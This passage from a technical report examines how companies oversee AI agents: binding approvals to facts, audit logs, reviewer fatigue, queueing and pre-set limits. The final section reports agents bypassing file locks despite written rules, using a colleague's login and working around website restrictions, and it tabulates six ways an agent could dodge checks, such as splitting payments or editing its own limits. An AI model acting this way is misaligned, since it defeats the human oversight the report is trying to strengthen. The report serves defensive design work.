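Any change inside the read set permanently cancels the allowance, so the system would need a new decision even if the insurer later corrected the estimate back to 4,800 dollars. Changes outside the read set, such as a new telephone number, do not affect the allowance.

A simple check of the amount just before payment would also have caught the 7,200 dollars, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. The commercial property example is a better argument for their design. Suppose a senior underwriter reviews the three exceptions and approves the policy, and an inspector then reports a fourth. A last-minute check for a senior approval will find one, but only a system that recorded what the underwriter knew at the time can detect that the approval doesn't cover the new exception.

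Both kinds of change could affect the refund. If the customer's bank returned the 4,000 dollars over the weekend, running the rules again on Monday would trigger the double-payment rule. If the customer instead wrote on Sunday that only a detachable leaf of the table was cracked, none of the retailer's rules would cover the message. If the manager had already approved the full refund, the system would need a record that the approval was based on the customer's description of the damage.

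The refund is still over 1,000 dollars at Monday's recheck, so the large-refund rule will match again and send it back to the manager, who has just approved it. A current approval should therefore satisfy the rule that caused the escalation, but no other rule.

### Binding the approval to the action and the facts

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, gives a way to tie an approval to both the action and the facts. When the system authorizes an action, it calculates a code

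τ = MAC*ₖ*(*a*, *π*(*z*), *n*).

Here *a* is the exact action, *z* is the state of the system, *π*(*z*) is the part of that state relevant to the authorization, and *n* is a number that the system will accept only once. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that nobody can forge without the secret key *k*. Just before the action runs, the system checks the code against the current action and relevant state. If the amount, the account or the approver's authority has changed, the code no longer matches and the action doesn't run. The system also refuses the action if *n* has already been used.

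Shu tested the parts of this design on 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in a security benchmark. A script changed the circumstances between authorization and execution, and in 4,403 cases the change made the action invalid.

| What the system compared before running the action | Invalid actions that ran |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it relied on the original check) | 100% |
| The action only | 60.5% |
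| The facts and permissions only | 39.0% |
| Both | 0% |

All four versions ran every action that was still valid. The middle rows show that neither comparison can replace the other. A system that compares only the action will still make the original payment after the manager has withdrawn approval. One that compares only the facts can let the agent substitute a different payment.

The zero result is less impressive because the script changed things the system was built to compare. When Shu tried the design on an outside set of 2,560 attacks, 25% got through. A binding protects only the facts included in it, and many of these attacks depended on facts the code doesn't cover, such as where a piece of data came from.

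Listing every fact in the case file would also be a mistake. Bhadane and colleagues tested a version that cancelled an allowance whenever anything in the file changed. In five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, it made 74 extra decisions and needlessly cancelled all five allowances, while the version with a list of relevant facts cancelled none. An early version of Shu's system compared permissions by their internal identifiers, so it refused legitimate actions when other software regenerated the same permission under a new identifier. For the refund, the list should include the amount paid, earlier refunds, any money returned by the bank, the photographs and the customer's messages about the damage. If the designers aren't sure whether a fact matters, they should include it, because an extra review is usually cheaper than a wrong payment.

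Codex's override lets a user approve one retry of a denied action. The approval holds only in the same context and doesn't extend to similar actions, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't list which changes in the facts would cancel it. Instead, Codex relies on the reviewing model to judge the action again. Suppose a developer approves deleting an old branch just as a colleague adds new work to it. The reviewing model might notice the new work if it looked up the branch, but a fixed check that compared the branch's latest change at approval and just before deletion would catch it every time.

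### What the 42-case replay found

Bhadane and colleagues tried their design on 42 short case histories they had written themselves, 27 with a failure and 15 without. A program replayed each history event by event, with scripted proposals in place of a live agent. They compared their system with one that judged each proposal only once.

| | Judges once | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals noticed as invalid after a later change (of 15) | 0 | 15 |
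| Affected actions held before they ran | 0 | 14 |
| Harmful effects (of 23 actions that the final facts ruled out) | 15 | 1 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily (of 15) | 0 | 1 |
| Proposals sent to a person (of 43) | 5 | 14 |

The rechecking system prevented all but one of the harmful effects. That one came from an action that was valid when the system sent it, but the facts changed before the outside system had finished carrying it out, so the remedy was to compensate for the effect afterwards. No recheck can fully prevent this unless the outside system takes part in the recheck. The system also held one action unnecessarily because an amount had changed, even though it stayed within the same approval limit.

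These numbers illustrate how the design works, but they are poor evidence of how much it would help. Bhadane and colleagues wrote both the rules and the cases, and they point out that the comparison system was deliberately unable to reconsider anything. They didn't test a system that reran its rules just before each action, which would have caught many of the same changes. They also used no live agents or production data and didn't measure delay. Still, escalations rose from 5 to 14, so a company with long waits and fast-changing cases might give its reviewers far more work.

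They also prove that no registered action can start without a current decision that permits it, under four assumptions. These are that every such action passes through the system, every relevant event reaches the log in time, nobody alters past entries, and no event comes between the final check and the action. The second assumption is probably the hardest to meet in an office. If the revised estimate of 7,200 dollars is unread in somebody's inbox, the system will treat the 4,800-dollar approval as current and pay.

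### Paying once

An approval should also stop working once the system has used it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) treats approval as a right to one execution. In its example, a company approves the payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor, which cancels the approval. If the approval is still current, the system marks it as used before sending the payment, so neither a retry after an error nor a second program attempting the same payment can use it again.

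Suppose the retailer's system marks the approval as used and sends the refund, but the connection fails before the payment company replies. The system can't tell whether the customer has received the money. If it sends the refund again, it may pay 8,000 dollars in total, and if it gives up, it may pay nothing.

The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, a unique identifier that the system attaches to the payment and reuses on every retry. A payment company that supports these keys recognizes a retry and doesn't pay again. Bhadane and colleagues' system records an unconfirmed action as pending, together with its key. If the outside system doesn't recognize keys, people may notice duplicates only when they compare the accounts, so a person should investigate an unconfirmed payment before anyone retries it.

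### The audit record, field by field

AWS recommends logging the operation under review, the reviewer's identity, the times of the notice and the response, the decision, the reason and any further escalation. Bhadane and colleagues add the facts behind the decision, the version of the rules and the authority the reviewer claimed. The record below combines both lists for the dining table example, with invented details.

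| Field | Purpose | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Links all later entries | R-20718, proposed on Friday, November 27, 2026, at 17:52 |
| Agent | Identifies the software and the task | Refund agent, version 3.2, answering a complaint about order 61144 |
| Action | Fixes what the reviewer is approving | Refund $4,000 to the card that paid for the order |
| Rule and verdict | Explains the hold | Policy version 14, large-refund rule, escalate |
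| Facts | Lets the system notice later changes | Customer paid $4,000; no earlier refunds; no money returned by the bank; delivered November 9; four photographs; one message about damage |
| Agent's statement | Keeps opinion apart from fact | "The crack is consistent with damage in transit." |
| Assignment | Shows who was responsible, and from when | Support manager, notified at 17:52; second manager from Monday at 11:00; deny on Tuesday at 18:00 |
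| Decision | Names the person and their authority | Approved on Monday at 9:40 by employee 2207, support manager |
| Reason | Lets others judge the decision | "Photos match the model we sold. Packaging has the carrier's damage sticker." |
| Recheck | Shows that the approval still applied | Monday at 9:41, no listed fact changed, one payment allowed |
| Effect | Shows what happened | Card processor confirmed $4,000 at 9:41, payment key R-20718-1 |

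Different programs may hold different parts of this information. AWS's workflow software records when a task paused and resumed, but AWS tells developers to add the approval application's own log to record the reviewer and the reason. If the request number isn't in both logs, someone would have to match their entries by time, which is difficult when a manager approves several refunds in a minute.

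The software that holds and runs the action should write this record, rather than the agent. It already has the exact arguments and the result, so it doesn't need the agent to supply them. The agent might leave out a fact by mistake, as the insurance agent did when it turned three exceptions into one, and planted instructions in a customer's message could lead it to write something false. The record should still include the agent's explanation, in a field labelled as such. The agent also shouldn't have credentials that would let it change the log.

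### Protecting the record from changes

The record grows over several days, and an *append-only* log protects its earlier entries because new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. If the system instead stored the record as one row and updated it at each step, anyone who could update the row could also replace Friday's facts with Monday's. In an append-only log, the refund would have separate entries for the proposal, the assignment, the decision, the recheck and the effect, all with the same request number. If the manager recorded the wrong reason, a later entry would correct it and the original would remain.

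Administrators can often get around such restrictions, so many logs also use a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*entry*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose somebody changes the approved amount from 4,000 to 2,500 dollars after the payment, to make it look as if the agent overpaid. The decision entry then no longer matches its fingerprint, and recalculating the fingerprint breaks the link to the recheck entry. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate every later fingerprint in the log as well.

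Somebody with control of the whole log can do that. A chain also can't reveal that entries are missing from the end, as they were in Shaw's crash tests, because the remaining entries still match. The retailer can guard against both problems by regularly sending the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to a system that different people control. To avoid losing entries in a crash, the check should confirm that an entry is on disk before returning its verdict.

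Personal data needs separate treatment, because a customer may be entitled to have photographs deleted, and deleting them from a chained log would break the chain. The log can hold a fingerprint of each photograph while the photograph stays in ordinary storage. None of these measures ensures that an entry was correct when the system recorded it, so the chain would also preserve a wrong delivery date.

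### Matching each decision with its effect

A record of the decision proves only that the system allowed the refund. The payment may have failed afterwards, or an employee may have sent a different amount through another program. Tallam's architecture therefore links each decision, in a single evidence record, to what the network, identity, endpoint and data controls did in response.

The retailer could do something similar every night by comparing its log with the payment company's statement. If the log shows that a payment was allowed but the statement doesn't include it, a customer may still be waiting. A payment that the log doesn't show as allowed means that a person or program has bypassed the check. Two payments with the same request number point to a faulty retry, and a difference in the amount means that the software didn't run the action the manager approved. The statement has to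 come from the payment company, because a record of what the retailer's own software tried to do would miss most of these problems.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation.

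Article 12 lists required log fields for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The law doesn't mention hash chains or records of effects.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because they don't capture the unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight behind many serious failures. This is an interpretation of Article 12, which doesn't mention delegation. But it would be hard to monitor how a system operates without knowing who reviewed its actions and what they saw. The assignment, decision and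 reason fields in the refund record would supply part of that information.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that fit the risks and the system's autonomy. It doesn't require a person to approve each action. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

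An escalate verdict can help a company meet only part of this duty. A manager who can refuse a single refund may still be unable to stop the agent or reverse a refund that the check allowed without escalating it. Biometric identification again has a stricter rule, under which at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

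Neither duty applies yet. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, took effect on July 27, 2026. It left the wording of Articles 12 and 14 alone but postponed them:

- *December 2, 2027* for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- *August 2, 2028* for AI in products that already come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

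Systems on the market before the relevant date come under these duties only if their design changes significantly after it. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. The European Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify where the Act's requirements for AI in regulated products may be limited because other EU product law gives at least equal protection.

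The refund agent would probably fall outside both lists. The property claims agent probably would too, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A company that used a similar agent to decide on loans would probably come under the first deadline.

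## Keeping human review attentive and within capacity

An audit record can prove that a support manager approved the 4,000-dollar refund, but not that the manager looked at the photographs. Whether reviewers check the evidence depends largely on how many requests they receive and what information each request includes.

### Anthropic's test of people who approve commands

The 13.6% catch rate used earlier to set thresholds comes from a study published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. At one point in each session, the test replaced the text of a permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text had changed.

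The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake had no consequences for them. An engineer responsible for a live payment system would probably read more carefully. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may also be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the later results. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have stopped. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making its own classifier the default. These limits are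 unlikely to account for the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

Developers' own accounts support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes were about as likely to say this as the rest (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance).

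Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspect diffs, the exact lines that an agent has changed, were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands. The survey can't show cause and effect, but it suggests that giving reviewers something concrete to inspect helps more than warning them.

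### Prompts, plans and the size of the question

Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes all the intended work, so the user can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a prompt shows one command whose purpose the user may have to guess. The gap in refusal rates suggests that people engage more with a few large questions than with many small ones.

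The two rates don't show that people are better at catching harm in plans than in commands. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and a 3% refusal rate for commands isn't necessarily too low, because most commands are harmless. The testers in Anthropic's study saw a dangerous command but no dangerous plan, so their results don't show how often people catch harm in plans.

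Approving a plan also doesn't control what the agent does next. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use agents, reports that some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to how it works. A plan to refund everyone affected by a damaged shipment may be sensible, but the agent could still pay a customer whose order was on a different truck. The manager should instead approve a list of, say, 12 orders and amounts, and the check should allow only those refunds. The manager then answers one question instead of 12, and each payment is still tied to its exact arguments.

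A reviewer can also be asked to approve too much at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs, some of which replace many decisions with one grant for a whole session, so the person granting it has no particular action to judge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend a middle course, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and the reviewer then sees all the changes together. This suits edits that a programmer can still discard, but payments need review before the agent makes them.

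### Why escalating more can make a system less safe

A check that escalates more actions gives its reviewers more work, and tired reviewers miss more. Turan modeled this effect with the set of 125 coding-agent actions. In the model, the probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on *ℓ*, the number of reviews so far:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity. When *C* is 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th review, and 20% from the 65th onward.

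The check scores each action for risk and escalates those at or above a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions past the check, but it also sends the reviewer more routine ones, which use up attention. Turan tried a range of thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got past either the check or the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
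|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. Turan compared two escalation thresholds for a reviewer with a capacity of 25. Under the threshold that escalated 88% of routine actions, sending 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. Under the one that escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100. With about 250, the attack was equally successful under both.

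Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The percentages are high partly because the set contains so many hard cases. Anthropic's study gives two rough points on a real curve, both far below the perfect performance Turan assumes for a fresh reviewer. In the earlier refund example, a reviewer had to catch more than 10.2% of harmful actions for escalation to be worth its cost. Someone who performed like Anthropic's testers would exceed that rate at the start of a session but fall below it after 50 prompts.

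Some experimental evidence also supports escalating selectively. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which targeted escalation improved the detection rate by about 15% compared with oversight of every case, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### How long cases wait

Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose one reviewer takes two minutes per case on average, or 30 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, decision times follow an exponential distribution (a standard assumption in queueing theory), and the reviewer takes cases in order, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(30 − *λ*) hours.

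| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Cases that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | Under 0.1% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 61% |

If referrals rise from 24 to 29 an hour, the average case takes six times as long to clear. At 30 an hour, the backlog grows without limit, because the reviewer can never make up for time lost in quiet spells.

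Uneven cases make the wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula in which the average wait before a review starts is

*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × the average decision time.

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *c* is the standard deviation of decision times divided by their average. In the example above, *c* is 1, and the wait at 24 cases an hour is eight minutes. If 18 refunds in 19 took one minute and the other took 20, the average decision time would still be two minutes, but the wait would rise to 22.

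Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a long queue weakens review even if nobody is tired. Every extra minute on one case delays all the cases behind it. When the agents are busiest, a reviewer who wants to keep the whole workflow moving should therefore check fewer of the AI's outputs and spend less time on each.

How much delay is acceptable depends on the action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for controlling agents that ties the time allowed for a human response to the action's reversibility window, the period in which someone can still undo it. An honest customer can wait an hour for a refund. But if a temporary account freeze lapses after 30 minutes without confirmation, a reviewer receiving 29 cases an hour would be too late for 61% of them.

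### What share of a fleet's actions a team can review

The share of actions a team can review is the number of cases its reviewers can take in an hour divided by the number of actions its agents propose in that time. Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each propose 60 actions an hour, or 3,000 in total. One reviewer taking 24 cases an hour covers 0.8% of them. Four reviewers cover 3.2%, and if they share one queue, the average case takes about three and a half minutes, including waiting time, instead of ten. Reviewing every action would take 125 people. If 7.2% of actions needed approval, as in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the company would need nine reviewers.

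Even these numbers hold only if reviewers stay attentive all day. At 24 cases an hour, a reviewer reaches 50 cases in just over two hours. If the company limits each reviewer to 50 cases a day, four reviewers can cover 200 of the 24,000 actions that the agents propose in eight hours, again 0.8%. The rules therefore have to settle more than 99% of actions without a person.

The choice of agent also affects the review load. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of cases and the other for 29.6%. A company comparing agents should measure how many cases need review as well as accuracy.

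Naito (2026) calculates in *Flow-by-Flow* that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes capping the load that institutions admit for review. The argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work. A company can cap its load more easily because it decides how many agents to run.

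### Caps on review load

A cap can limit the number of cases each reviewer receives in a day, the number waiting at once, or both. The designer must then decide what happens to a case that arrives after the cap is reached. If the system allows the action without review, an attacker can fill the queue with harmless requests and send the malicious one last. Raising the risk threshold for referral whenever reviewers are busy has a milder form of the same weakness. If the system denies the action instead, the attacker can't get a payment this way but can block honest customers.

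For refunds, it is probably best to keep the extra cases on hold and slow the agents down. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, gives each agent and session a budget for tool calls, spending and the number of changes in a given period. Separate budgets also keep one hijacked agent from filling the queue for all the others.

A cap doesn't reduce the need for review, so a team that reaches it every week has a problem to fix. Its rules may escalate too many actions, or the company may be running more agents than it can supervise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene among the failures to plan for.

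### Showing exact arguments and effects

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a harmful action if the screen omits the information needed to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and traces 31 to approval prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

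*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

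| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

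Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Organizing the same facts around their effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. Reviewers took at least twice as long with the most informative screens as with the plainest one, so a team that adopts them will review fewer cases.

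For the refund agent, a useful statement would be "this would send 4,000 dollars to a card that the customer added yesterday". The manager could find both facts in the file but might not connect them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether the action can be undone.

Software can observe the effects of a shell command instead of predicting them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace, without network access, and reports which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. The same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, and the report shows which files it deleted. If the reviewer refuses the command, the system restores the earlier state.

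In tests on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroys files, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks under the new system, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The new system also blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. The reviewer in these tests was a language model, so the results don't show how much the same reports would help human reviewers. The method also can't rehearse a payment, because restoring a folder doesn't reverse a transfer to another bank.

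### Planted test cases and other measures of attention

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally giving them a made-up harmful case. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They base this on research on automation in general, not on a trial with people who review agents. Anthropic's study was in effect a large test of this kind, and it shows that the method can reveal a problem that approval records alone would not.

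Suppose the retailer adds two false claims a day to the 40 real ones a manager reviews. The system marks them in a field the manager can't see, so that no money is paid if the manager approves one. After 20 working days, the manager has judged 40 planted claims. If the manager caught 32, the true catch rate for such claims is probably between 65% and 90%. That is precise enough to distinguish a good reviewer from an inattentive one, and the planted claims add only about 5% to the manager's work. But they must be realistic for the estimate to be useful, because even an inattentive manager would catch claims with obviously copied photographs.

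Planted cases may also improve attention, because people look harder when they expect to find something. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, half the requests were harmful, and people approved 55% of the harmful ones even with the plainest screen. In Anthropic's study, each session had one dangerous command, and participants approved 86% of these commands. The tasks and participants differed between the studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

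Decision times and override rates (the share of requests that a reviewer refuses or changes) are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for complicated cases that take no longer than simple ones. Both measures can mislead. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were faster with the best screen than with the full log, yet they approved fewer harmful requests. A falling override rate can mean either that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped reading. If the manager's override rate falls from 8% to 3% but the catch rate on planted claims stays the same, the agent has probably improved.

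All these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, and people will adapt to any number that affects their pay. A manager judged on decision time, for example, can leave a case open for another minute. Many teams, however, collect too little data. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they log or audit agents' actions.

### Independent second reviewers

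If two reviewers each catch 80% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 96%. In practice, reviewers' mistakes are usually related. Anthropic's study allows a direct check of this, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 commands.

The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. Of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, the testers caught 137, or 15%. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have required asking a person about every command.

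A second reviewer is more useful when given different information or a different question from the first. The support manager and the fraud team look at different facts about a bank transfer, so if one makes an error, the other isn't much more likely to make one too. Two support managers reading the same summary would be far less independent. The second reviewer should also decide before seeing the first one's answer, since people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already read. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer shouldn't benefit from approval, which rules out a manager whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly.

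Requiring two reviews per case halves the number of cases a team can handle, so a second reviewer makes sense mainly for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse.

### Limits set in advance instead of approvals

Because people review individual actions poorly, a company might stop asking them to and have them set firm limits beforehand instead. A limit works as well on the five-hundredth action as on the first. The people who write it can spend an afternoon on it and test it on past cases. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies this approach to the most dangerous actions, and denies agents any deletion in live systems.

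*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a ceiling on the consequences of any single action, set independently of the team that built the agent. The ceiling applies however confident the agent is. The total also needs a limit, because 100 refunds of 900 dollars cost the retailer 90,000 dollars, though each is below the 1,000-dollar limit.

People don't necessarily use the chance to set limits, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages. One group approved each action itself, one had a model handle the routine ones, and one set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting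 and reading private information.

The group with rules blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group asked to approve every action and 54% for the group with the model. People in the rules group had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules cut the number of prompts per person from 18 to about 11, but fewer prompts didn't make people more careful here. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter.

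This is stronger evidence against making "ask" the default than against setting limits. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. But people chose "never" for only 16 rules, and those who did may have been more cautious anyway. Yan also put some later participants in the rules group instead of randomizing them. A company can avoid part of the problem by having someone with authority set firm limits for everyone.

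The case for keeping individual approval is strongest for irreversible actions. A company can ban most of them, but some are occasionally necessary, and whether one is safe may depend on facts that nobody could have put in a rule, such as whether an old backup is the last copy of a customer's records. Such actions should also be rare enough for a reviewer to give each one proper time. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

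Giving people fewer actions to review won't by itself make their reviews good, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Before an irreversible action is approved, the reviewer needs to see what it would do, and a second person should judge it independently. Where possible, the company should make the action reversible instead. If it keeps deleted records for 30 days, a manager doesn't have to approve each deletion and can spend the time reviewing bank transfers, which are much harder to reverse.

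## Stopping the agent from avoiding the check

A support manager can stop a false 4,000-dollar refund only if it reaches the manager's queue, and an agent can keep it out without any hostile intent. Developers train agents to finish tasks, so agents learn to get past obstacles that delay them, including missing files, failed connections and holds.

Anthropic gives four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what the action will affect, instructions planted by an attacker, and a goal of the model's own. Anthropic had not seen agents pursue their own goals in practice when it published this list in the spring. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further to achieve it than the user would approve. For example, it may use a password it happened to find.

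### How agents respond to limits

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured overeagerness in three recent models. Lim and Neo cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had another model continue each one by writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands. With three models and three situations, this made 900 tests.

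In one situation, the agent had to change a file, but the file was locked. The models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of every 100 sessions. The error message didn't indicate whether the lock was deliberate, so an agent could reasonably have mistaken it for a fault. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written project rule against editing or unlocking such files. Two of the models stopped bypassing the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and then reasoned, "I need to work around it."

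In another situation, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was accessible. The models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of sessions. The true rate may be higher, because in some sessions the agent never came across the colleague's login.

Agents also tend to persist when they can't get past a limit. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without security restrictions of the kind that companies use. The strictest setting blocked most of the internet, made system folders read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they met them only as errors. On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the results changed as follows:

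| Outcome | Unrestricted | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Most of this persistence was probably harmless. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from building alternatives, such as compiling a tool the agent couldn't download. Claude Code and Codex encourage agents to look for a permitted alternative after a denial. But an agent that searches for another way to finish may find one that nobody thought to guard. The study measured what the restrictions cost, so it doesn't show how often agents find such unguarded routes.

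Agents have also worked around restrictions outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October and earlier in which Claude acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, got around limits in its own web-fetching tool, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to a local police department. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. These cases don't show how often Claude works around restrictions, because there is no count of the times it respected one.

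### Kinds of avoidance and their defences

An agent can avoid a check in at least six ways, and each needs a different defence.

| Avoidance | Example with the refund agent | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked route | The agent issues store credit, which no rule covers | One gate for all consequential actions, which also holds the credentials |
| Splitting | The agent pays several refunds, each below the limit | Totals for each order, customer and day |
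| Repeated attempts | The agent proposes a refused refund again | Stored denials and a denial limit |
| Persuasion | The agent's note overstates the evidence | A reviewer that doesn't rely on the agent's arguments |
| Changed rules | The agent raises its own limit | Rules and facts that the agent can't edit |
| Silence | The agent closes the complaint without proposing a refund | Rewards for escalating, and reviews of closed cases |

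### One gate for every consequential action

The defence against unchecked routes comes from early work on computer security. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, described a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or equipment. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

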